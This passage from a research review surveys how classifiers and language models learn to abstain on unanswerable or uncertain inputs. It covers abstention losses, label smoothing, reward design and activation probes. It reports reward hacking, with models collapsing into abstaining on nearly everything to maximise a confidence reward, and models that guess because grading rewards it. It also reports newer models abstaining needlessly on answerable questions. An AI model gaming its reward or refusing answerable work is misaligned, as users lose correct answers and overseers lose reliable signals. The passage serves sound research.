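Here $p_y$ is the share bet on the right class, and $p_{\text{abstain}}$ is the share held in reserve. Suppose one class is right with probability $q$ and the remaining probability is spread thinly over many others. If $q$ exceeds $1/o$, the best reserve is $o(1-q)/(o-1)$; otherwise, the network should bet nothing. With $o=2$, the best reserve is 0.1 for $q=0.95$, 0.4 for $q=0.8$ and 1 for $q=0.5$. In this idealised case, the reserve ranks inputs as $q$ does, so it adds no information beyond a good estimate of the class probability.

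Self-Adaptive Training also adds an abstention class, but it uses the network's own history to decide which examples are hard. As *Self-Adaptive Training* (2021) explains, the method keeps a running average $t$ of the probability that the network has given to each example's label. The loss is

$$-t\log p_y-(1-t)\log p_{\text{abstain}}.$$

For an example with $t=0.3$, the loss is lowest when the network assigns a probability of 0.3 to the label and 0.7 to abstention. For $t$ near 1, the loss is almost the same as ordinary cross-entropy. The loss reduces the influence of wrong labels, but it could also teach the network to abstain on a rare exception it hasn't learned yet.

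These methods learn to abstain where training labels are hard to predict. They don't need unanswerable examples, which makes them convenient but also limits them. If questions like the Duval one are easy and the training data contain no questions like the Davis one, none of the three losses trains the network to abstain on the Davis question.

Another approach is to train a separate model to predict whether the classifier is wrong. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, note that a highly accurate classifier makes few or no mistakes on its training data, so the second model has little to learn from. Some methods reserve half of the training data for the second model, but *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* warns that this may weaken the classifier when data are scarce.

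### Training on inputs that should have low confidence

A network can also learn from additional examples on which it should be unsure. *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization* (2023) combines the usual loss on labelled data with a term that lowers confidence on the additional examples. These can be unfamiliar inputs or held-out inputs that the classifier got wrong. Hein and colleagues similarly train on noise images.

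Classifiers trained this way tend to miss unanswerable inputs that don't resemble the added examples. A photo classifier trained to be unsure about house numbers may still be confident about an unfamiliar breed of dog. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues' readouts on language-model activations were less accurate when the unanswerable training examples were all easy to recognise. Adding unanswerable examples that closely resemble answerable ones would address this, although a uniform penalty would work against it.

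### Do trained outputs beat ordinary confidence?

Early results favoured outputs trained to abstain. The table gives CIFAR-10 results from *Self-Adaptive Training* (2020). The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of its mistakes that each method rejected at 90% coverage.

| Method | Error at full coverage (%) | Error at 90% coverage (%) | Mistakes rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
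| Highest probability | 6.79 | 2.89 | 62 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 6.79 | 2.92 | 61 |
| SelectiveNet | 6.79 | 2.43 | 68 |
| Deep Gamblers | 6.12 | 2.19 | 68 |
| Self-Adaptive Training | 6.05 | 1.93 | 71 |

At 90% coverage, Self-Adaptive Training made a third fewer errors than using the highest probability as the confidence score. Part of this gain came from a more accurate classifier, although the last column suggests that the ranking was better too. The figures for the other methods come from their original papers, so differences in training could also have contributed.

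Each method trained a different network, so the comparison also doesn't show whether the abstention output was responsible. Feng, Ahmed and colleagues tested this in *Towards Better Selective Classification* (2023), which Xia and colleagues cite as a challenge to these methods. They kept the networks trained by these methods but ranked inputs by the ordinary class probabilities instead of the abstention signal. This gave better results on every dataset and at every coverage, without extra computation. The special training evidently helps, but apparently by producing a better classifier. Feng and colleagues improved results further by adding a loss term that favours confident predictions, the opposite of the regularisers discussed below.

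Rabanser and Papernot's 2025 experiments compare single networks with ensembles. The next table shows results for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-100. The shortfall is the area between the actual accuracy–coverage curve and the curve for a perfect ranking. Lower values are better in both columns.

| Method | Shortfall | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 0.086 | 0.142 |
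| With temperature scaling | 0.085 | 0.008 |
| Self-Adaptive Training | 0.081 | 0.116 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.065 | 0.019 |

The ensemble reduced the shortfall by 24%, compared with 6% for Self-Adaptive Training and 1% for temperature scaling. But a better network helped more than any of these methods. Rabanser and Papernot report that a ResNet-18 had a shortfall of 0.033 using the highest probability alone.

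To check whether the networks' confidence missed information about their mistakes, they also trained a small additional network to predict which answers were wrong from internal features of held-out images. They then compared its predictions with the classifier's own confidence. On CIFAR-100, the additional network's advantage grew during training for ordinary networks, but hardly at all for Self-Adaptive Training or ensembles. On Stanford Cars, which has 196 types of car, it grew for every method except the ensemble. A classifier's confidence can therefore be unreliable even when its features contain the information needed to detect a mistake.

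The ranking became less reliable when the test data changed. The shortfall grew as Rabanser and Papernot corrupted CIFAR-10 images more severely, and when they tested a cancer classifier on tissue images from a different hospital. The shortfall was also larger when the questions were more ambiguous. When a language model with 4 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions, it was 0.018 on the easiest quarter and 0.316 on the quarter with the least agreement about the answer.

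The choice of measure can change which method looks best. Suppose system A answers 10 of 100 inputs and gets one wrong, while system B answers 50 and gets four wrong. A has the higher selective risk (the error rate among answered inputs), 10% against 8%, but it gives a wrong answer on only 1% of all inputs, compared with 4% for B. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub et al., 2024) proposes measuring the share of all inputs answered wrongly, averaged over all thresholds. This measure substantially changed the ranking of 13 confidence scores on five of six datasets. Small differences between methods are therefore weak evidence that one is better.

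### Why label smoothing makes abstention worse

Label smoothing is one of the most common regularisers for image classifiers. It takes a small fraction $\alpha$ of the target probability from the right class and spreads it evenly over all classes, including the right one. With $\alpha=0.1$ and 1,000 classes, the target is 0.9001 for the right class and 0.0001 for every other class.

Xia and colleagues trained two types of image classifier on ImageNet and a network that labels each pixel in Cityscapes street scenes, varying only the strength of label smoothing. Smoothing sometimes reduced the error rate at full coverage, but it consistently increased the error rate at lower coverage, and stronger smoothing did more harm. On ImageNet, the networks trained with smoothing had to reject almost every image to keep the error rate on the rest at 1%.

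Another experiment tested classifiers on a mix of 40,000 ImageNet photographs and 50,889 sketches of the same classes. The table shows results for the 10% of images on which each classifier was most confident.

| Smoothing strength | Sketches accepted | Error on accepted photographs (%) | Error on accepted sketches (%) | Overall error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,148 | 1.2 | 6.4 | 1.8 |
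| 0.1 | 1,666 | 2.3 | 17.8 | 5.2 |
| 0.2 | 2,280 | 3.3 | 24.1 | 8.5 |
| 0.3 | 2,362 | 3.8 | 27.4 | 10.0 |

Smoothing lowered the error rate on the whole mix, but the strongest smoothing produced more than five times as many errors among the most confident answers.

This is surprising because the smoothed targets preserve the correct ranking. If a network learned them perfectly with $\alpha=0.1$ and 1,000 classes, true probabilities of 0.95 and 0.50 would become 0.855 and 0.450, still in the right order. Xia and colleagues think the harm arises because a network fits some inputs better than others. Compared with ordinary cross-entropy, label smoothing adds the following term to the gradient for the highest class score:

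$$\alpha\Big(1-P_{\text{error}}-\frac{1}{K}\Big),$$

where $P_{\text{error}}$ is the probability that the prediction is wrong and $K$ is the number of classes. A larger value pushes the score down harder. With the same settings, the push is 0.095 for a prediction with a 5% chance of being wrong, but only 0.050 for one with a 50% chance. If the network was equally confident in both, smoothing makes it less confident in the better one.

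Their measurements support this explanation. Among predictions with the same highest probability, the maximum logit was higher for wrong answers than for right ones in networks trained with smoothing, but differed little in networks trained without it.

This pattern also suggests a correction, called logit normalisation, which doesn't require retraining. It subtracts the average class score from each score, then divides the highest result by the overall size of the score vector:

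$$\text{confidence}=\frac{\max_k v_k}{\big(\sum_k |v_k|^p\big)^{1/p}},$$

where $v_k$ is the centred score of class $k$, and researchers choose $p$ on separate data. For example, scores of (3, −1, −1, −1) and (4, 1, −2.5, −2.5) both give a highest probability of about 0.95. With $p=2$, their normalised confidences are 0.87 and 0.74. The correction ranks the second input lower, which helps because a higher maximum logit at the same probability is a warning sign in a smoothed network. It greatly improved abstention in networks trained with label smoothing but did little for the others.

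Label smoothing changes the training targets, whereas a Jacobian penalty limits how strongly the network responds to changes in its input. These results are therefore evidence about Jacobian penalties only by analogy. The analogy has some support, since MacDonald and colleagues found that networks trained with smoother labels had a smaller Jacobian. But Xia and colleagues' explanation depends on how likely the label is to match the prediction, and an ordinary Jacobian penalty on the scores doesn't use the label. If such a penalty damages the ranking, it probably does so in another way.

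### Calibration methods and confident mistakes

Zhu and colleagues (not the team that paired answerable and unanswerable questions) found similar harm from several methods meant to improve calibration, including mixup and focal loss. Mixup trains a network on blends of two images, with labels blended to match. Focal loss gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies confidently. The table shows results for a 110-layer residual network. AUROC measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, and the middle column shows how many mistakes are accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of right answers.

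| Training method | AUROC on CIFAR-10 | Mistakes accepted on CIFAR-10 (%) | AUROC on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.908 | 45.0 | 0.850 |
| Mixup | 0.869 | 41.2 | 0.840 |
| Label smoothing | 0.819 | 44.8 | 0.829 |
| Focal loss | 0.907 | 45.9 | 0.842 |

Mixup reduced the calibration error on CIFAR-10 from 4.1% to 3.0% and focal loss reduced it to 1.6%, but neither improved AUROC. Zhu and colleagues attribute the worse rankings to lower confidence in right answers, which makes those answers harder to separate from mistakes. They found similar harm on ImageNet. Temperature scaling didn't help either, and even the best temperature, chosen using the test answers, made a negligible difference.

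In the middle column, however, mixup accepted fewer wrong answers than ordinary training at a threshold that accepts nearly all right answers, even though its AUROC was lower. Mixup must therefore be worse at separating right from wrong among the more confident answers, as label smoothing was. This matters most to a system that answers only when it is very sure, such as one that applies Chow's rule with $c=25$.

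The results for mixup also vary between datasets. On CIFAR-10, it raised the average selective risk over all coverages from 1.0% to 1.5%, while label smoothing raised it to 2.5%. On CIFAR-100, mixup lowered this average for three of the four network types tested, partly because it made the networks more accurate.

Mixup resembles a smoothness penalty more than label smoothing does, because it trains the output to change gradually between images. But unlike mixup, a Jacobian penalty acts around each training input and doesn't blend labels. JacHess improved calibration on language tasks, but this doesn't show that it improves the ranking of predictions by confidence, since mixup and focal loss also improved calibration without improving that ranking on CIFAR-10.

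Smoothness with respect to the network's weights may also help. Zhu and colleagues detected mistakes better by combining two techniques for finding flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. This lowered confidence in wrong answers while preserving it in right ones. But flatness with respect to the weights doesn't require the output to be flat with respect to the input, so the result doesn't directly support a Jacobian penalty.

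### Training the ranking itself

Xin and colleagues address the ranking more directly. Their method, error regularisation, adds a penalty whenever the network is more confident about an example with a larger error than about one with a smaller error:

$$\lambda\sum_{i,j:\;e_i>e_j}\max(0,\,s_i-s_j)^2.$$

Here $s_i$ is the highest class probability for example $i$, and $e_i$ is its error. If the network is wrong with confidence 0.9 on one example and right with confidence 0.6 on another, the pair adds 0.09 times $\lambda$ to the loss. If the confidences are reversed, the pair adds nothing. Training compares only examples in the same batch. One version sets $e_i$ to 1 if the network currently gets the example wrong and 0 otherwise. The other averages past mistakes, which still provides a signal once the network gets every training example right.

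Across three language tasks and four models, the better of the two versions reduced the area under the risk–coverage curve by about 10% on average, with little effect on accuracy. This average somewhat overstates the gain because Xin and colleagues picked the better version using the same data they used for evaluation. For BERT Large on MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the two versions reduced the area by 14% and 17%. The version based on past mistakes made BERT Base slightly worse on another task.

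Xin and colleagues also tested inputs for which no available answer was correct. In MNLI, the second sentence can follow from the first, contradict it or do neither. They removed the "neither" examples from training but kept them in the test, where they made up about a third of the data. BERT Large scored 64.8% when it had to answer every example, and 72.9% when it could abstain below the best confidence threshold. They chose this threshold using the test answers, so 72.9% is a best case. Error regularisation reduced the area under the risk–coverage curve by up to 21%, but left the best accuracy almost unchanged, at 72.7% or 73.1% depending on the version, so the improvement was mostly at other thresholds.

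Error regularisation is easier to combine with a smooth network than a loss that requires large margins, because it only requires a wrong answer to have lower confidence than a right one, by any amount. If the network answers the Duval question correctly with confidence 0.56 and the Davis question incorrectly with confidence 0.55, the pair incurs no penalty, and a threshold between the two values separates them. However, the penalty can act directly on the Davis question only if that question is in the training data.

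## How well do language models learn to abstain?

Language models can learn to abstain, but ordinary training and grading rarely reward it. Changing the training reward works more reliably than stating a penalty in the prompt. Some models distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions internally but still answer both. Getting a model to abstain on the right questions is harder, since a badly chosen reward can make it abstain on almost every question.

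### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) argues that optimising models for such tests trains them to guess. In one of its examples, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday, although the prompt asked for a date only if the model knew it. A random guess has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so on average it scores more than abstaining.

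Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first abstains on the other 40, while the second guesses and gets 8 of them right. Ordinary grading gives the first model 60 points and the second 68. If a point were deducted for each of the second model's 32 wrong answers, it would score only 36. In terms of Chow's rule, ordinary grading sets the penalty for a wrong answer to zero, so any chance of being right justifies an answer. Kalai and colleagues want the most widely used benchmarks to change their scoring, because adding a few tests for false answers would leave the main incentive to guess in place.

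Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) provide some direct evidence in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. They trained models with reinforcement learning, which makes responses that earn a high reward more likely. In their HotpotQA-Modified dataset, each question comes with source texts, but they removed two of these texts at random, so some questions lack the evidence needed to answer them. On the hardest group of questions, a Qwen 3 model with 4 billion parameters abstained 26.6% of the time before training and 6.0% after training that rewarded only correct answers. Its accuracy on this group rose from 11.4% to 21.3%, but its share of wrong answers also rose, from about 62% to 73%.

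Kalai and colleagues also argue that models would make errors before any such grading, because producing a valid statement is at least as hard as recognising one. Imagine a test that mixes valid statements with an equal number of random false ones, and classifies a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. The model's own error rate is then at least

$$2\times\text{misclassification rate}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta,$$

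where $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and false statements, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration. If the test misclassifies 30% of birthday claims, and each person has 364 wrong birthdays for every right one, the model gets nearly 60% wrong when $\delta$ is small. A related result is that if 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training data, a model that has had no further training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

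Neither argument fully explains a wrong answer to the Davis question. The bound is most useful for arbitrary facts that a model can't work out, but the passage about Jacksonville contains enough to show that the question has no answer. SQuAD 2.0 gives full credit for abstaining on this question, so its grading doesn't reward guessing.

### How often current models abstain

*AbstentionBench* combines 20 datasets, but its scores are not very precise. According to *TIAR* (2026), a language model judges whether each response counts as abstaining, and it agreed with human annotators 82.3% of the time. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) notes that the benchmark divides questions only into answerable and unanswerable. A model therefore loses credit for abstaining on an answerable question that is too hard for it, even if its answer would have been wrong.

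*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) tests newer models on multiple-choice questions. In one version, the researchers deleted the correct option and told the models that they could answer "none". Eleven models chose a wrong option between 12% and 97.5% of the time. Across six benchmarks with deleted answers, Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest rate of false answers, but its rate ranged from 17% on a reading test to 54% on medical questions with images. The Qwen models answered at least 90% of the unanswerable questions on every benchmark.

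A test like this can't show whether a model also abstains too often. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) measures both errors by asking each question twice, once with the correct answer among the options and once with a wrong answer in its place.

Some of the newest models often abstain needlessly. *EarthRecord* (2026) asks AI agents about changes in land use over four decades of satellite images. Only 12 of its questions lack sufficient evidence, and each model attempted them three times. Ten models abstained in at least 30 of these 36 attempts, while Gemini 3 Flash abstained in only 5. But OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also abstained in 38.8% of attempts at questions that required recognising something in the images, usually without looking at an image. It declined 25 of these questions all three times, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those 25 correctly every time.

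Whether this much caution is worthwhile depends on how serious a mistake would be. The following counts, inferred from the percentages, are for GPT-6 Astra and a related model on 41 recognition questions that need a map.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 | 1 | 72 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 88 | 25 | 10 |

If a correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0, GPT-6 Sol scores higher than GPT-6 Astra when the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 1.6 points. With a larger penalty, GPT-6 Astra scores higher, even though it answers fewer than half of the questions.

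### Does stating the penalty help?

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tested whether a prompt could offset the incentive to guess. They told 11 models that a correct answer scored 1 point, "I don't know" scored 0, and a wrong answer lost 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. The prompt asked for the answer that would maximise the expected score. A control prompt allowed abstention but stated no penalty.

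On 1,273 medical exam questions, no model abstained under any of the five prompts, although their error rates ranged from 6% to 36%. With a penalty of 25 points per wrong answer, a model that is wrong 6% of the time averages 0.94 − 0.06 × 25 = −0.56 points per question, while abstaining on every question would score 0.

The prompts had more effect on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that were harder for the models. GPT-4o abstained on 4.9% of these without a stated penalty and on 20.8% when the penalty for a wrong answer was 100 points. DeepSeek-V3's abstention rate rose from 1.6% to 10.9%. These changes are in the right direction but much too small. At a penalty of 100, an answer is worth giving only if it is more than 99% likely to be right, yet GPT-4o answered 79% of the questions. All 11 models are old, and the *EarthRecord* results suggest that some newer ones abstain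 much more readily.

Examples in the prompt can work better than a stated penalty. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) tested models on answerable questions and on unanswerable ones, which lack information, rest on a false premise or have no known answer. Including five worked examples in the prompt, one of them unanswerable, raised the abstention rate of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 9.4% to 59.2% on unanswerable questions, and from 18.8% to 23.2% on answerable ones. The 32-billion-parameter version also improved, from 56.9% to 66.2% on unanswerable questions, but the 7-billion-parameter version did not.

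The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. The medical and science questions all have answers, so the model has to estimate whether it can find them. Liang and colleagues' unanswerable questions contain a flaw that a model can identify, and a single example may be enough to show the model that it should abstain.

### Putting the penalty into training

Mohamadi and colleagues had more success when they used the same scoring as a reward for reinforcement learning. They first trained a small Qwen3 model on 80,000 logic puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. Without a penalty, it got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With a penalty of 1, it abstained on about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones, and its error rate fell below 2%.

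They then trained a separate model, Qwen3.5 with 4 billion parameters, on difficult competition mathematics.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Correct (%) | Abstained (%) | Wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5 | 0.1 | 11.4 |
| 1 | 87.6 | 6.1 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 85.8 | 8.2 | 6.1 |
| 5 | 81.8 | 13.0 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 62.9 | 34.4 | 2.8 |

The smallest penalty removed almost half of the wrong answers while reducing correct answers by less than one point. About 1.4 points of this improvement came from fewer badly formatted responses, which count as wrong. The largest penalty was much less efficient, removing 8.7 points of wrong answers and 25.6 points of correct ones compared with no penalty.

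A model trained with a given penalty for wrong answers doesn't always score best under that penalty. When a wrong answer loses 5 points, the model trained with a penalty of 1 averages 0.564 points per question, slightly more than the 0.557 of the model trained with a penalty of 5. Large penalties can also make training unstable. On the logic puzzles, a model trained with a penalty of 10 abstained on 97% of easy puzzles at one stage before returning to about 10%. With a penalty of 20, the model ended up abstaining on everything.

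Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model on the mathematics problems and stated the penalty in each prompt, which would be more convenient than training a separate model for each penalty. The single model's abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across penalties, compared with 34 points for separately trained models.

Having several models can still be useful. In one arrangement, the most cautious model tries each problem first and passes it to a less cautious one whenever it abstains. This arrangement solved 90.0% of the mathematics problems with an average of 1.58 attempts per problem. But with the unpenalised model at the end of the chain, 10.0% of the answers were still wrong, so most of the safety gained from abstaining was lost.

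These experiments show that models can learn to abstain when they are likely to be wrong. But every problem had an answer, so the experiments don't show whether the same reward would teach a model to detect that a small change has made a question unanswerable.

### Penalising needless abstention

Liang and colleagues trained on unanswerable questions, which made up about 30% of their reinforcement-learning data. The model earned 0.3 points for abstaining on an unanswerable question, plus 0.7 if it correctly explained what was missing. On an answerable question, it earned 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer, and lost 1 point for abstaining.

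This last penalty has a large effect on when a model should abstain. Suppose the model would answer 70% of answerable questions correctly and correctly explains what is missing for 80% of unanswerable ones. Abstaining on an unanswerable question then scores 0.86 points on average. With the penalty, the model should abstain only if the question is at least 66% likely to be unanswerable, compared with 45% without it.

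The table shows results for the 3-billion-parameter model. The last row comes from a version that Liang and colleagues trained without unanswerable questions.

| Training | Accuracy on answerable questions (%) | Abstained on answerable questions (%) | Abstained on unanswerable questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 |
| No penalty for needless abstention | 46.1 | 36.2 | 82.4 |
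| Penalty of 0.5 | 57.1 | 22.8 | 63.9 |
| Penalty of 1 | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 |
| No unanswerable questions | 67.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 |

The penalty cut needless abstention by almost half, and the model still abstained on most unanswerable questions. However, a version trained without unanswerable questions was 10 points more accurate on answerable ones, so learning to abstain does seem to have reduced accuracy. Liang and colleagues' conclusion that the gain did not come from sacrificing performance on answerable questions is true in comparison with the original model, but not with this version.

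The reward also encourages guessing on hard questions. If the model recognises that a question has an answer but can't find it, it loses a point for abstaining but nothing for a wrong answer. Mohamadi and colleagues' reward does the reverse. To teach a model to abstain both when a question is flawed and when it is too difficult, a reward would need to penalise wrong answers as well as needless abstention.

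### How a confidence reward can make a model give up

Tan and colleagues studied models that give an answer together with a confidence $s$ between 0 and 1. The aim was to improve accuracy and calibration at the same time. Two of their rewards use the logarithm of the stated confidence:

| Reward | If the answer is right | If the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | $\ln s$ | $\ln(1-s)$ |
| Log-1 | $1+\ln s$ | $\ln(1-s)$ |

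The two rewards differ only in the extra point for a correct answer. Both encourage honest confidence in a given answer, but log loss doesn't encourage the model to get the answer right. Its highest possible value is 0, and a model can get arbitrarily close to that by replying "unknown" with a confidence near 0. A model that attempts an answer with a 90% chance of being right, and reports that confidence, earns −0.33 on average, so giving up earns a higher reward even on an easy question.

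The next table shows the average reward for an honest attempt. Giving up earns about 0 under all three rewards. The last reward, Brier-1, is $1-(1-s)^2$ for a right answer and $-s^2$ for a wrong one.

| Chance of being right | Log loss | Log-1 | Brier-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.33 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| 0.6 | −0.67 | −0.07 | 0.36 |

With Log-1, attempting a question is worthwhile only if the chance of success exceeds about 65%. With Brier-1, the average reward is the square of that chance, so attempting is always worthwhile.

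After training with log loss, Qwen 3 with 4 billion parameters abstained on 99.9% of a set of difficult mathematics problems, and its accuracy was 0.1%. After training with Log-1, it abstained on 0.55%, and its accuracy was 78.7%. But Log-1's extra point doesn't always prevent collapse. Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters got 42% of these problems right after training for correctness alone, so many of them were probably below the 65% threshold. With Log-1, its accuracy fell to almost zero.

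Log-1 also led Qwen 3 to abstain on 39.6% of HotpotQA-Modified questions, including 66.4% of the hardest group and 6.8% of the easiest. Tan and colleagues treat this as exploiting the reward, because every question in the dataset has a correct answer. Someone using the system might disagree, since abstaining is reasonable when the necessary source text is missing. Tan and colleagues say their work doesn't settle which behaviour is preferable in such cases.

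### Using the model's own token probabilities

All of these rewards require someone to know the correct answers, or at least which questions have one. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, avoid this by using the probabilities that a model gives to the tokens of its own answer:

1. Let the model answer each training question, and average the logarithms of its token probabilities.
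2. Rank the questions by this average.
3. For the lowest-ranked questions, set the training target to "I'm not sure."
4. For the rest, use the model's original answer, whether or not it is right.
5. Fine-tune the model on these targets.

They tested six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions. Before fine-tuning, the average separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.86. For three of the models, the table compares error rates among answered questions under their label-free method and under one that uses correctness labels to choose the questions for abstention. The last column is the share of questions answered with the label-free method.

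| Model | Original error (%) | With labels (%) | Without labels (%) | Coverage without labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7 | 40.0 | 38.5 | 19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.5 | 14.9 | 16.4 | 38 |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.0 | 21.8 | 18.5 | 9 |

Asaria and colleagues found no statistically detectable difference between the two methods on any of the six models. The methods may still differ, since the test had only 700 questions and each method had only one training run per model. The improvement also required answering very few questions. Qwen3-4B made far fewer errors per answer, but it declined 91% of the questions.

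The method can't detect confident mistakes. Asaria and colleagues report that 36% of all questions received a wrong answer with confidence too high for the method to flag. This figure must come from a looser threshold than those in the table, because at the table's coverages at most about 7% of all questions received a wrong answer. Fine-tuning can also reinforce confident mistakes, since step 4 uses them as training targets. If a reading system gives "1968" a high probability on the Davis question, the method would train it to keep that answer. A smoothness penalty could make this more likely by keeping the probabilities for the Duval and Davis questions close together, although nobody seems to have tested this combination.

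### Can a classifier read answerability from inside the model?

Simple classifiers on a model's internal activations can detect unanswerable questions that confidence scores might miss. Kamiński and colleagues trained such classifiers on six datasets, and each worked well on the dataset it was trained on. The researchers also tested each classifier on the other datasets without retraining it.

| Classifier trained on | Tested on | AUROC across six models |
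|---|---|---|
| Maths with missing information | Another set of such maths problems | 0.77–0.97 |
| Passages that lack the answer | Another set of such passages | 0.77–0.90 |
| Maths or SQuAD 2.0 | The other of the two | 0.38–0.94 |
| Questions that nobody can answer | Maths with missing information | 0.46–0.57 |

The classifiers carried over well between datasets with the same reason for abstaining, but much less reliably between datasets with different reasons. A value below 0.5 means the classifier tended to rank answerable questions as more likely to be unanswerable than the questions that actually were. The range in the third row also depends on which layer of the model the classifier uses.

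Models appear to represent unknowable questions separately from questions with missing information, but some of this separation may reflect differences in wording. When Kamiński and colleagues removed the part of the activations that word frequencies could predict, transfer from unknowable questions to maths rose above 0.65 in three of the six models. They leave open whether models represent the two kinds of question separately.

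The classifiers failed more clearly in conversations where the user revealed one requirement at a time. Classifiers trained on single questions usually classified the information as sufficient one or two turns too early. Retraining them on conversations fixed this, but then they did no better than a classifier that used only the user's words.

Good detection didn't guarantee better behaviour either. Kamiński and colleagues used the retrained classifier to decide when a model should ask for more information before answering. The success rate of conversations was within 0.08 of the rate with perfect detection, but not reliably higher than with no intervention. They attribute most of the remaining problem to how the models use the clarification. For single questions, the classifier improved abstention, but a one-line instruction to abstain worked better.

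### Recognising the problem and answering anyway

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, found a similar gap between detection and behaviour in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. (This is a different team from those that developed ALUM and SNGP.) They gave five open models maths problems with a missing or impossible condition. One problem, for example, uses an operation $\otimes$ without defining it.

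When the models failed to abstain, they either invented the missing information or kept reasoning until they hit the 10,000-token limit. Liu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning at various points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half the cases where a model had run out of tokens, at least one interruption produced a correct abstention. The models could also often explain what was wrong with the problem. Classifiers applied to their activations distinguished answerable from unanswerable problems more accurately as the reasoning went on, and most exceeded 80% accuracy by the end.

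DeepSeek-V3 behaved similarly in one of Mohamadi and colleagues' examples. In its reasoning, it wrote that the problem didn't give one person's pay rise, mentioned the penalty for a wrong answer and drafted "I don't know" as the safest reply. It then gave an incorrect number as its answer.

These findings suggest that the failure may lie in the decision to answer rather than in how the model represents the problem. The evidence is not conclusive, because a classifier can find information in the activations that the model doesn't use, and asking a model why a problem is unanswerable reveals that something is wrong. An intervention by Liu and colleagues provides stronger evidence. They monitored the activations during reasoning and encouraged the model to abstain when the classifier detected an unanswerable problem.

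| Model | Abstained on unanswerable problems, before and after (%) | Accuracy on answerable problems, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9 → 60.9 | 62.0 → 60.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1 → 73.9 | 69.7 → 67.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2 → 78.2 | 66.6 → 65.0 |

Abstention rose sharply with little loss of accuracy, so the models already had most of what they needed to treat the two kinds of problem differently.

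If this holds more generally, the effect of a smoothness penalty could depend on where it acts. A penalty on the final scores might leave the Duval and Davis questions well separated in earlier layers, where a classifier could still tell them apart. JacHess penalises every layer, so it could also weaken the separation in those earlier layers. Both predictions are inferences from how the penalties work.

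### How the methods compare

The studies use different models and questions, so the table can't rank the methods precisely.

| Study and method | Labels needed | Cost | Needless abstention | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohamadi and colleagues, stated penalty | None | Longer prompt | Little, since models rarely abstained | Some effect on science questions, none on medical ones |
| Liang and colleagues, examples in the prompt | Five examples | Longer prompt | 13–23% of answerable questions | Helped two of three models |
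| Mohamadi and colleagues, penalty in training | Correct answers | One training run per penalty | 1–26 points fewer correct answers in maths | Similar trade-off on an unseen medical test |
| Liang and colleagues, training on unanswerable questions | Correct answers, answerability and what is missing | Two stages of training | 20% of answerable questions | Abstention on unanswerable questions rose 9–10 points on two unseen tests |
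| Tan and colleagues, confidence rewards | Correct answers | One training run | 0.24–99.9% of maths problems, depending on the reward | Varied with the model and dataset |
| Asaria and colleagues, token probabilities | None | Light fine-tuning | Substantial, with only 8–38% of questions answered | Tested only on short factual questions |
| Kamiński and colleagues, activation classifier | Answerability | Small classifier, no fine-tuning | Very high in maths with a threshold from other datasets | Good for the same reason to abstain, unreliable otherwise |
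| Liu and colleagues, classifier with intervention | Answerability | Monitoring during reasoning | Accuracy fell by at most 2.5 points | Tested only on maths |

None of these studies varied input smoothness, so they can't show whether a Jacobian penalty would strengthen or weaken any of the methods. A test of that would have to keep the reward and the prompt fixed. A single extra point for correct answers changed one model's abstention rate from 99.9% to 0.55%, and a change that large could easily hide the effect of a smoothness penalty.

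## Can a network be both smooth and able to abstain?

A network can be both smooth and able to abstain, at least for images. Researchers have trained classifiers that combine a smoothness penalty with an output for abstaining, and smoothing the abstention output has made unfamiliar images easier to detect. These methods work because they let the output change sharply where it has to. Each therefore relies on some assumption, such as which input changes are irrelevant, and can fail when that assumption is wrong. Nobody seems to have tested any of them on near misses like the Davis question.

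### Abstaining under attack

The closest match is CARL (Combined Abstention Robustness Learning), which trains an abstain class together with a Jacobian penalty. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, designed it as a defence against adversarial changes. They reason that a self-driving car can stop safely if it is unsure about an object, so abstaining on an altered image is acceptable. They define two kinds of error:

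- Natural error is the share of ordinary images that the classifier gets wrong or abstains on.
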